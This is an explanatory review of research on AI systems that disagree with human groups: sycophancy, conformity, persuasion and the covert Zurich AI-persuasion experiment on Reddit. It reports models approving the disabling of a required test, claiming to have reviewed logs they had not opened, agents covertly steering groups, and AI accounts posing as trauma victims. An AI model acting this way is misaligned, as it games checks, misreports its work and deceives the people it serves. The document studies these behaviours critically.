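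Even with these concessions, the deals kept 95% of the best possible value on average, and a slightly worse deal can be better than none. But counting objections is a poor way to judge an AI dissenter. Across all 19 models, the model had pushed back at least once in 86% of the negotiations that it failed by giving in. Reasoning for longer didn't make Claude Opus 5.5 hold firm more often. It gave in 96% of the time, compared with 90% at its default setting.

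Some models are also more likely to give in when several teammates agree. In a software task, a teammate asked the model to approve switching off a required test. Opus 5.5 approved in 22% of runs when one teammate asked, and in 43% to 48% when four or more backed the request. It approved in only 8% when the extra teammates were neutral, so team size alone did not explain the increase. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon never approved, however many teammates asked.

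In the safety and misconduct tasks, the models could cite a rule or a falsified record. Two colleagues who prefer the weaker applicant haven't broken any rule, so an AI that disagrees with them has only its own assessment to cite. The near-perfect safety scores therefore probably overstate how firmly it would object in that case.

An AI may also fail to object because it hasn't read the relevant evidence. In one task, the model had to review the test logs of sixteen teammates, one of whom had deleted incriminating entries. In 74% of runs, Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 checked only some of the logs, missed the deletion and still made a claim about all of them. But the flagship models reported the deletion whenever they opened the altered log. If an AI raises no objection to the option a group favours, it would help to ask which files the AI read.

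### How easily models agree with one another

Shao used language models to replay the 100 human discussions of the card puzzle. Each agent started with the answer one participant had given before the discussion. Of the 45 human groups in which everyone posted something, 51% ended in full agreement. When agents replayed those 45 discussions, they reached full agreement in 85% of groups with the model in chat mode and in 96% when it reasoned first.

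The reasoning agents' agreement was a poor sign that they were right. Shao also replaced the familiar letters and numbers on the puzzle's cards with ordinary words, so that the model couldn't recall the published solution. The agents still agreed in almost every group, but the share of groups that agreed on a wrong answer rose from 12% with the original cards to 74%.

Agents in the two modes seem to have agreed for different reasons. When Shao kept the agents from seeing one another's messages on the original puzzle, agreement in chat mode fell from 87% to 31%, so most of it came from reading those messages. In reasoning mode, agreement fell only from 100% to 91%, so those agents, which were copies of one model, mostly reached the same answer separately. A company that asked a second copy of its AI whether an objection was sound would therefore get very little independent checking.

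Shao assigned the agents their starting answers, so the results don't show that they abandoned minority views of their own. An agent might also have dropped its answer because it had worked out a better one. The experiment used one puzzle and mainly one model. But a devil's advocate prompt assigns a position in much the same way, and only 17% of the reasoning agents' final answers were the ones they had started with.

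Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, came closer to testing whether a model keeps a view it has reached alone. They ran a version of Asch's experiment on 12 open-weight (publicly downloadable) models. Each model saw seven other participants give the same wrong answer. The models switched to that answer in 13.3% of trials. The rate rose to 17.4% when the researchers described the other participants as fellow AIs. It was 11.8% when they described them as humans, which isn't reliably different from 13.3%. Asch's participants went along much more often, but the tasks differ too much to conclude that models are more independent than people.

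A correct ally reduced conformity much less in the models than in Asch's participants. When the ally belonged to the same group as the majority, the models conformed about as much as they did with no ally. In the hiring chat, the two senior colleagues and the quiet one are all human, so her speaking up might do little to help the AI hold to a correct view, even if the AI's dissent helps her.

Asking the models to reason before answering halved their conformity, to 6.7%. In negotiations, however, Wu and colleagues found that longer reasoning made models concede more. Perhaps reasoning helps a model check its answer when the question has a correct one, and helps it find grounds for compromise when a teammate is threatening to leave. Choosing between applicants involves some checking and some compromise.

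### Why telling an AI to object doesn't teach it when to

One possible remedy for models that give in too easily is to instruct them not to. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) asked GPT-5.4-mini factual questions and had a simulated user repeatedly argue for a different answer. The model scored 59.6% with no special instructions and 81.9% when told to put accuracy ahead of agreement and to hold its position unless it heard a good reason to change.

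This may not show better judgement. The simulated user's role was to lead the model away from its answer, so a model that ignored everything the user said would also have done well.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, designed a test that a model can't pass by always keeping its first answer. On half of the questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggestion it then received was correct. The suggestion came either from the user, with no support, or from a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook or an expert.

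| Model | Adopted the user's suggestion | Adopted the trustworthy source's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |

Each model followed the user about four-fifths as often as it followed the trustworthy source. By that comparison, Opus 5 was no better at telling strong grounds from weak ones, though it looks far less sycophantic because it was harder to persuade overall.

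Instructions against sycophancy had a similar effect within a single model. They mentioned only the user, yet they also made models less willing to accept corrections from trustworthy sources. The drop in sycophancy and the drop in accepting corrections were closely correlated, at 0.87 for the four frontier models. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) reports the same danger in training, where models that learn to be sceptical of users can end up rejecting true information.

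An AI objects when it rates the case against the group as strong enough to pass a threshold. An instruction to object lowers that threshold, but it gives the model no new facts about the applicants and no better way of weighing them.

In a hypothetical example, an AI objects to 40% of a group's wrong choices and 10% of its right ones. If its developer tells it to speak up more and those figures rise to 80% and 50%, it catches twice as many mistakes. But it is then only 1.6 times as likely to object when the group is wrong as when it is right, down from four times, so members have less reason to take any particular objection seriously. If the AI had to object every time, it would be equally likely to object whether the group was right or wrong.

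Models have some judgement about when to give way. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found that they gave way more often when their original answer was wrong, and that reasoning helped them keep right answers more than wrong ones, although they still abandoned some right answers. In *MT-PingEval* (2026), which tested pairs of models on games where each held private information, Gemini 2.5 models were far more likely to accept a partner's early proposal when it was correct.

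How much a model can write before it answers also seems to affect the balance between abandoning right answers and correcting wrong ones (*Room to Reconsider*, 2026). Developers of group-chat agents often set tight length limits, such as the 20 words in Yan and colleagues' experiment. Letting the AI reason privately before it posts a short message might avoid the problem.

Shapira and colleagues also found that models followed a user's false claim about as often when told that only a private grader, and not the user, would see the answer. Reading the claim seems to have been enough to sway them, even with no user to please. A developer could therefore also have the AI assess both applicants before it reads what anyone in the chat prefers. If the AI later withdrew its objection, the team could check whether someone had raised a new fact or people had just kept disagreeing.

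Designers can also have two AIs argue opposite sides every time, which avoids the question of when an AI should object. *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025) tested this with people who judged factual claims about COVID-19, many of whom had strong prior beliefs. Their judgments were 10% more accurate overall after a debate than after consulting a single AI adviser. A debate requires more of listeners, though, because they have to decide which AI is right.

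### What people do when an AI disagrees with them

*Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* looks closely at how people respond to criticism. In the study, 45 design students each worked alone to redesign a city website for reporting problems such as potholes. After a first draft, a third reflected on their work without help. Another third followed written prompts about conflicts between the people the site would serve. The rest received eight objections from an AI agent, which spoke on behalf of such people in a deliberately adversarial tone. All the students then revised their drafts.

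| Average per student | Reflected alone | Written prompts | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas added | 2.13 | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Ideas edited | 0.53 | 1.60 | 1.93 |
| Reconsidered what makes the design effective (out of 7) | 4.00 | 5.47 | 5.47 |

The agent led students to reconsider and edit their ideas clearly more than unaided reflection did, but not clearly more than the written prompts, which used much of the same material. It may differ from the prompts in the kind of change it led to, since five students rewrote ideas after facing the agent, compared with one who used the prompts and none who reflected alone. One of the five had planned a chatbot to answer every question online. After the agent objected that some older people don't use computers or smartphones, the student changed the plan so that the chatbot would refer people to the city's call centre.

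That student was responding to the content of an objection, and others were selective too. Of the 125 labels that students attached to the agent's points, half were "useful" and about a quarter "not useful". But the researchers didn't measure whether the designs improved. They also let students mark ideas that the agent should leave alone, and eleven of the fifteen did. Some protected their plan to use AI or a chatbot, which may have been what needed questioning. A hiring team with the same option might shield its favourite applicant from objections.

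The accuracy of predictions is easier to check. In *Conversing with a disagreeing LLM improves people’s inaccurate predictions*, 807 adults made 4,564 predictions about future events and discussed each with a model that either supported or criticised their reasoning. When their initial prediction was wrong, people were more accurate after talking to the critical model than after talking to the supportive one. However, talking to a model made initially accurate predictions worse.

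This is some of the best evidence that an AI should object selectively, but it is weaker evidence that people can tell good objections from bad ones. People who gave equal weight to every objection would produce much the same pattern, because an AI that disagrees with a badly wrong prediction will usually push it towards the truth, while almost any change to a nearly perfect prediction will make it worse.

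*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides better evidence that content matters. Its 1,500 participants made decisions from a set of 30 tasks, such as dividing an investment or forecasting the stock market. They first said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot offered 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Even so, it brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together and made them slightly more accurate on tasks with a correct answer.

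People moved closer together when the chatbot gave a larger share of opposing arguments and when it stated more facts. In tasks with a correct answer, it also helped when the chatbot mentioned a number close to that answer. These are correlations, but they suggest people were using the information. The time they spent chatting made no difference, so having more time to think probably doesn't explain the result.

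### Liking an AI that disagrees

People can take an objection into account and still resent the AI for raising it. Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss three policy questions with versions of their model that differed in how readily they agreed. People rated the version that put accuracy first as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, although it was instructed to be respectful. They changed their minds roughly as often with every version, but those who talked to the accuracy-first version were more likely to become less confident than those who talked to the ordinary one.

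Lower confidence could help a group at risk of groupthink, and it wouldn't show up in a count of changed minds. But lower confidence could also make a junior member who is right less willing to speak.

Developers use the ratings to adjust their products. In three experiments with 2,405 people, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* found that one conversation with a flattering AI made people more convinced that they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair it. They still trusted and preferred the flattering AI. According to Stanford (2026), the research found that chatbots affirmed users' actions even when they were harmful or illegal.

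However, more flattery doesn't always increase approval. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people considered a chatbot less useful and less enjoyable when it agreed with them even more than usual. Naveed and Fain made their model more sycophantic than its default and found no gain in ratings. Users may like about as much agreement as they are used to. Because ordinary chatbots already agree a great deal, a company that judged an AI dissenter by user ratings would still tend to make it agree more.

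### How people can discount an AI and still be persuaded

IÉSEG's *Are we more likely to believe AI when it is wrong?* describes three experiments by researchers at the French business school. When events went as people expected, they tended to dismiss an AI that contradicted them, and often assumed it was malfunctioning. After a surprise, however, they stopped trying to solve the original problem on their own. A group that agrees has had no surprise, so it may be least receptive to an AI's objection when it most needs one.

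Yet AI can be very persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with people who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international debating competition. Each tried to persuade members of the public to support a position on a British policy question. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, the debaters raised agreement by 8.3 percentage points, and the AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Of the people who had opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI.

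Most of the AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it did exactly as well as debaters who had received extra coaching. An AI that posts short messages in a group chat would lose the advantage of length, but it could still argue about as well as a coached debating champion.

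Attention partly explains these opposite findings. The people in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments had agreed to a conversation and had nobody else to talk to. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, some seniors scrolled past the AI's messages, so its arguments couldn't persuade them. When people do read an AI's arguments, knowing that an AI wrote them doesn't seem to make them less persuasive. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, found that labeled messages were as persuasive as unlabeled ones.

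People can also discount an AI in general while learning from particular things it says, which is how Conlon and Schwardmann explain their results. Someone who knows that chatbots flatter will ignore the usual amount of encouragement but pay attention when the chatbot raises a serious doubt. The same reasoning would apply in reverse to a devil's advocate. If a team expects the AI to raise three strong objections to any choice and it raises only a weak one, that is mild evidence that the choice is sound.

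Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* describes experiments in which people preferred agents that seemed human but were more likely to change their answers for agents that seemed robotic. The researcher attributes this to people's belief that machines are more objective. An AI dissenter could therefore get poor ratings and still change the decision.

### When persuasion becomes the risk

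Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how much a chatbot can persuade people who aren't trying to discuss politics with it. They recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot for everyday purposes. For eight weeks, some people had a chatbot that argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Others used an ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation in which it openly tried to change their mind.

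Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about a $1,500 monthly payment. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 percentage points on the same question.

The chatbot rarely had an opportunity to discuss basic income. Even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about economics, 40% of the people in the covert group never had a conversation that mentioned it. But lack of exposure can't fully explain why the covert effect was smaller. If the entire effect came from the other 60%, it would average only about 0.057 standard deviations among them, roughly a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark is probably much less persuasive than a conversation devoted to the subject. The researchers also measured the effect of the open conversation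 immediately, before it could fade. In an earlier test on the same platform, about social media, an effect of 0.168 had shrunk to 0.101 three weeks later.

This is reassuring about chatbots that people use for recipes and travel plans, but much less so about an AI in a hiring chat. There the applicants are already the topic, because the group has invited the AI to discuss the decision it might distort. The group may also choose before the effect of a good argument has worn off.

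The AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' study argued for whichever position the researchers gave it, so its persuasiveness did not depend on being right. An AI that argues equally well for either job applicant will lead a hiring panel to reverse some bad decisions and some good ones. If many companies use the same model, its mistakes could push all their panels in the same direction.

### What a single user can't show about a group

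People may respond differently to an AI's objections in a group than when they are alone with it. One design student who worked alone with an agent said it was easy to ignore its aggressive tone and concentrate on the information. That might have been harder if the agent had called the idea naive in front of senior colleagues the student wanted to impress. The student also had to deal with each objection personally, whereas a member of a group can wait for someone else to reply.

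An objection can also change how people see one another. Penn State's *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* describes a study in which people consulted a chatbot playing a human doctor, and the doctor then asked an AI for a second opinion. As the title indicates, disagreement from the AI may make patients trust the doctor less. In the hiring chat, an objection to one colleague's preferred candidate could lower the others' opinion of that colleague. Studies that measure only whether the colleague changed their mind would not detect this effect.

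Researchers also can't convert the rate at which individuals change their minds into a rate for groups. Suppose all three colleagues favour the first applicant, and the AI's objection would persuade each of them 30% of the time if they read it alone. If they decide independently and then vote, at least two will switch in about 22% of cases. All three will switch, as a unanimous decision would require, in fewer than 3%. But colleagues who talk don't decide independently. One person who finds the objection convincing may win over the other two, or may see their reactions and say nothing.

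## Interviews, longer collaborations and real use

Who else is listening partly determines whether someone speaks up when an AI's objection half convinces them. How long the AI has been on the team may also matter, as may whether the team knows it is an AI. Experiments that put strangers in a chat for ten or twenty minutes can't show much of this. Interviews, a five-week study of student teams and a secret experiment on Reddit show more, but they mostly record what people did and said, and only sometimes establish what caused it.

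### Arguing with an AI while a colleague watches

Johnson, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her*, recorded 18 pairs of friends, colleagues or partners on video calls with Lisa, a voice agent with a cartoon face. The pairs were advising an imaginary high school on three questions, including how to divide the limited space in a school on Mars. The researchers told one person to favour science labs and the other to favour gyms and mental health spaces. They instructed Lisa to push for cultural and creative spaces, without telling the pair.

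Every pair tried three arrangements:

- At the table, Lisa appeared beside the two people and could speak when the conversation paused.
- At the edge, Lisa could only raise a hand until someone invited it in, and either person could send it out again.
- In the private version, Lisa was missing from the shared call, and each person could leave to consult it alone.

When Lisa was in the shared call, people disagreed with it openly. The person with the stronger preference usually objected first, and their partner then joined in. But in interviews, people said they had been politer than they would have been alone. One explained that with a partner watching, "You're afraid of the judgment of other humans". Participants knew they didn't need to spare Lisa's feelings, but being curt with it could still have made them look rude to each other.

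This politeness gave Lisa more chances to influence the pairs. They invited it to speak during pauses and asked it to check conclusions they had already agreed on, and Lisa used those chances to promote its own preference.

The recordings show that people rarely disagreed with Lisa in private, although they had expected to be tougher on it there. They asked a specific question, accepted the answer if it seemed to support their idea, and left the conversation if it didn't. One person asked about cooking as a way to bring students together. Lisa praised the idea and suggested that students trace each ingredient around the world, which served the agenda the researchers had given it. Another pair agreed to build a course around cultural experiences, consulted Lisa separately, and came back talking about trade.

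Private access also made some pairs more competitive. One person asked Lisa for an argument that would "destroy" their partner's reasoning, and people regularly reported only the parts of its answers that suited them. If the three hiring colleagues each had a private AI dissenter, they might use it mainly to object to one another.

Because each pair used all three arrangements in varying order, the differences in behaviour probably came from the arrangements, although these changed both how visible Lisa was and how much control people had. The explanation that people feared each other's judgement and the evidence on how carefully they checked what Lisa told them both come from self-reports. People with strong preferences said they watched for its errors more when it sat at the edge than when they consulted it privately. Among those with flexible preferences, the difference was not significant.

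When Lisa was at the table, pairs who had reached agreement tended to ignore its disagreement, even though a dissenter would have been most useful then. One participant summed up the reaction as "well, who cares?" When pairs had invited Lisa in from the edge, however, some people kept arguing with it after they had agreed with each other. Perhaps people feel they owe an answer to an objection they asked for.

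Pairs also rarely sent Lisa back to the edge, even when it visibly frustrated them, partly because doing so could mean negotiating with a partner who wanted it to stay. A team that can mute its AI dissenter might likewise leave it unmuted and stop listening to it.

### When the AI is a bit off

In another study, people found it easy to criticise an AI in front of others. For *Reconfiguring Collaboration*, Otsuka and Murai (2025) built a tool called Mizmi for the KJ method, a Japanese technique in which a group writes ideas on cards, sorts them into clusters and names each cluster. Mizmi suggests the clusters and names. They prompted the model to sound like a detective thinking out loud and to point out surprising facts and hidden patterns.

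Two experienced facilitators used Mizmi for an hour and a half to sort survey responses from a workshop they had run, and a group of three used it for 11 hours to plan a project of their own. In interviews, participants said that Mizmi's suggestions didn't quite match what they had written. One called them "a bit off" and thought this reduced conflict, because nobody could insist that a suggestion was right and nobody in the room had written it. Another said this gave everyone an easy place to start saying what they really thought.

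This seems to contradict the experience with Lisa, but the two AIs had very different roles in the group. Lisa had a name, a voice and a seat, so people showed it the manners they would show a coworker. Mizmi put drafts on a screen for the group to correct, so criticising a draft was a way of cooperating. An AI dissenter could perhaps do the same by posting a rough case for the second applicant and asking the team to fix it, instead of telling them they had chosen badly.

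Mizmi didn't argue against either group, so the study is only indirect evidence about dissent. It came closest to dissenting when it brought back leftover cards. It typically left 30–40% of items unclustered at first, then put them back into the next round of sorting. One participant noticed that ideas he hadn't cared much about moved up in priority as a result. A quiet colleague's point could return this way without anyone having to defend it.

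The evidence is thin, even for an interview study. Apart from the interviewers, there were five participants, all men in their thirties or forties, and no group worked without the AI for comparison. The researchers did not measure psychological safety. They had built the tool and had known members of the second group for years, which may have made people kinder about the tool's mistakes.

A study of imagined meetings offers a little support. Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026), in *The New Social Image*, showed 50 people videos of a team meeting with an AI. People generally reported more ownership of the work when the AI was less competent or took less initiative. But a developer can't safely make a dissenting AI less competent on purpose, because if it gets an applicant's record wrong, the team may feel relaxed and still turn down the better applicant.

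One member of Mizmi's second group was also unsure afterwards whether he had agreed with some things only because of the mood in the room. He wanted to review the conclusions alone or with his family. A questionnaire at the end of a session could record his agreement but miss his doubts the next day.

### Five weeks with the same teammate

In *Out of sync*, Nixon, Choi and two colleagues followed 17 student teams that met the same AI teammate, Alex Ivy, in weekly chats of about ten minutes. They randomly gave nine teams a "Cognitive Agent" and eight a "Supportive Agent". The Cognitive Agent challenged its teams mildly. When members agreed quickly, it asked what-if questions and raised the interests of people they hadn't considered, but its wording was tentative and it had no instruction to argue for the opposite side. The Supportive Agent invited quiet members to contribute and pointed out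 contributions that others had overlooked.

Students rated the challenger as more helpful than the Supportive Agent in every session. The gap was about 1.6 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.5 to 2.7, so even the low end is sizeable. It persisted over the five weeks, which is some evidence that people don't quickly tire of an AI that questions them. However, the Supportive Agent's instructions prevented it from proposing solutions or judging ideas, so students may have preferred the challenger because it had more to offer on the task. Students also gave higher ratings in sessions when the agent wrote more. Their earlier trust in AI did not predict their ratings.

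Students' ratings of their team's collaboration did change. They rated how well members had combined ideas, built on each other's ideas and dealt with disagreements. Teams with the Supportive Agent started with lower ratings than teams with the challenger and finished with higher ones. When the researchers randomly shuffled the two role labels among the teams 10,000 times, a pattern this strong appeared in about 1.5% of the shuffles. The use of positive words in students' spoken reflections followed a similar pattern.

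A study that stopped after the first session would therefore have found the challenger better on both measures. By the last session, the better choice depended on whether students' opinion of the AI or of their teamwork mattered more.

The Supportive Agent's encouragement may not have caused the improvement. Some students called it an "annoying cheerleader" or a "yes-man", and teams that rated their agent as less helpful improved more (a correlation of 0.64). These teams may have bonded over putting up with the agent. Riedl and colleagues similarly suggested that people unite against something that is obviously a machine.

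The crossover also depends heavily on the first session, and the researchers revised both agents after it. They point out that both roles changed at the same time and in similar ways, but similar revisions could have helped one role more than the other. They also left out one session because of a technical fault and another because its task prompt was much longer. They noticed the pattern in the same data they used to test it, so they treat it as a hypothesis to confirm in a new study.

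The researchers assigned the roles at random, so a difference between the two sets of teams can be evidence of cause and effect. But no team worked without an AI, so the study can't show whether the challenger damaged teamwork, improved it less than the other agent did, or had no effect on it. Also, although the study ran for five weeks, its five chats added up to less than an hour.

### Hidden AI accounts on r/changemyview

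The best-known real use of AI dissent was on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with nearly four million members. People post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. Every direct reply has to challenge some part of the opinion, and posters award a "delta" to comments they find convincing. Unlike the colleagues in the hiring chat, these posters had asked for objections.

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich answered such posts with AI-written arguments from accounts that appeared to belong to people. In *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a summary of their results, they describe the procedure:

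1. They randomly assigned each post to one of three versions of the AI. The first saw only the post. The second also received the author's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another AI had inferred from the author's posting history. The third had been trained on comments that had won deltas.
2. The AI wrote 16 possible replies, and a language model picked a winner through a knockout tournament.
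3. After a researcher had reviewed the reply for harmful content, an account posted it, usually about 15 minutes after the original post.

Some of the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to the forum moderators' statement in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The prompt used to infer users' personal details also included the false statement that the users had consented.

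| Who replied | Replies that won a delta |
|---|---|
| AI with the author's inferred details | 18% |
| AI with only the post | 17% |
| AI trained on successful comments | 9% |
| Human users | 3% |

The researchers randomised only the versions of the AI, so the comparison with human users is observational and these figures don't show that AI is six times as persuasive as people. The AI could also discard 15 drafts before posting one, which few people would do. The researchers excluded every post that its author or someone else later deleted, leaving 478 of 1,061. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the accounts posted 1,783 comments across the whole experiment and won 137 deltas, or about one for every 13 comments.

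A delta is still a public statement by a real person that an argument changed their view, so hidden AI dissent clearly had some effect outside the laboratory. It is much weaker evidence that anyone reasoned better. A poster who changed their mind because an AI posing as a trauma counsellor described her patients had relied on experience that didn't exist. Using details inferred about posters was among the most criticised parts of the experiment, but it made almost no difference. Comments earned deltas 18% of the time with those details and 17% without them.

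The researchers report that users never suggested the comments came from an AI. Reddit, however, removed 21 of the 34 accounts, according to Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*.

### After the forum found out

The researchers contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told the community on 26 April, according to *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a later analysis of the AI's comments. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but argued that telling people would have made the study impossible. The moderators complained to the university, which gave the lead researcher a formal warning but initially defended the project as valuable and low-risk.

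Reddit banned the accounts and said it would send the researchers formal legal demands. In 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, a university spokesperson said the ethics committee had advised the team to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules. The advice wasn't binding. The researchers decided not to publish their results, and the university said it would review such studies more strictly.

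Much of the discussion that followed was about trust among people. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether members would still believe they were talking to humans, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. A commenter on Retraction Watch's article predicted that if AI comments became common, "I at least would become unpersuadable". That would harm a forum devoted to changing minds more than distrust of AI would, because the commenter would also stop learning from people.

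These reactions are self-reports from people who chose to comment, so they can't show how many of the forum's members felt the same way or whether members changed their minds less often afterwards. Researchers could partly check this in the public record by comparing how often people awarded deltas, or accused each other of being bots, before and after 26 April.

It is also unclear from this episode how much of the anger was about the AI itself. Members objected to the secrecy, the profiling and the lack of consent as well, and *How Far Did They Go?* reports that reactions centred on the invented identities. Someone outraged that an AI had posed as a rape survivor might be only mildly annoyed to learn that one had argued with them about tax.

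Secrecy about an AI's role probably does some damage by itself. *PeerPen* (2026) reports interviews with people about AI-assisted writing in online mental health support. One interviewee said they would take a comment less seriously if they knew an AI had written it, and another called it "a violation of trust". But people looking for support may care more about sincerity than colleagues making a decision do.

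The suspicion can also fall on the wrong people. *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (2026) found that people using Botometer, a tool that estimates whether a Twitter account is automated, mainly checked ordinary, established accounts that posted about politics. The checked accounts were later more likely to stop posting than comparable ones, although some may have been bots that Twitter removed. If a team discovered a hidden AI in its chat, the next person to disagree might have to prove she was human before anyone considered her point.

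Disclosing that an account is automated avoids the deception, but it takes more than a line on a profile page. In *Towards Designing Social Interventions For Online Climate Change Denialism Discussions* (2025), researchers who posted in conspiracy communities identified their accounts as research bots only on the profiles, and they acknowledge that some people may not have noticed. *Truth Sleuth and Trend Bender* (2025) describes a YouTube account that introduced itself as an AI and challenged claims made in videos. YouTube removed many of its early comments, possibly as spam. Later comments drew some agreement and some arguments, and the researchers suspected that the AI label put some users off. They had no unlabelled account for comparison, so they couldn't determine how the label affected responses.

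### Assistants in ordinary group chats

Teams are much more likely to encounter an AI meant to help than one assigned to object. When OpenAI introduced group chats in ChatGPT in November 2025, it described an assistant that follows the conversation, decides when to respond or stay quiet, and answers when someone mentions it by name. A team that wanted regular objections would have to ask for them. The description doesn't show how often the assistant disagrees with a group, and finding out would require a sample of real conversations.

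Qadri and colleagues' interviews come closer to the hiring chat because they covered real teams that had an agent in their chats. The interviews are good evidence of how people felt about the agent and what they say they did, but they can't show whether the teams' decisions got better or worse.

None of these studies is a good field test of a dissenter that people know is an AI. A company could run one by randomly choosing which hiring decisions get an AI objection. If teams chose for themselves, they might use the AI mainly for difficult decisions, which would make it look harmful, or only when they had time to think, which would make it look useful. The company could record each team member's private preference before the discussion, ask about trust every few months, and check a year later how the people it hired were doing. It would also need to find out how many decisions teams had started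 making in chats without the AI.
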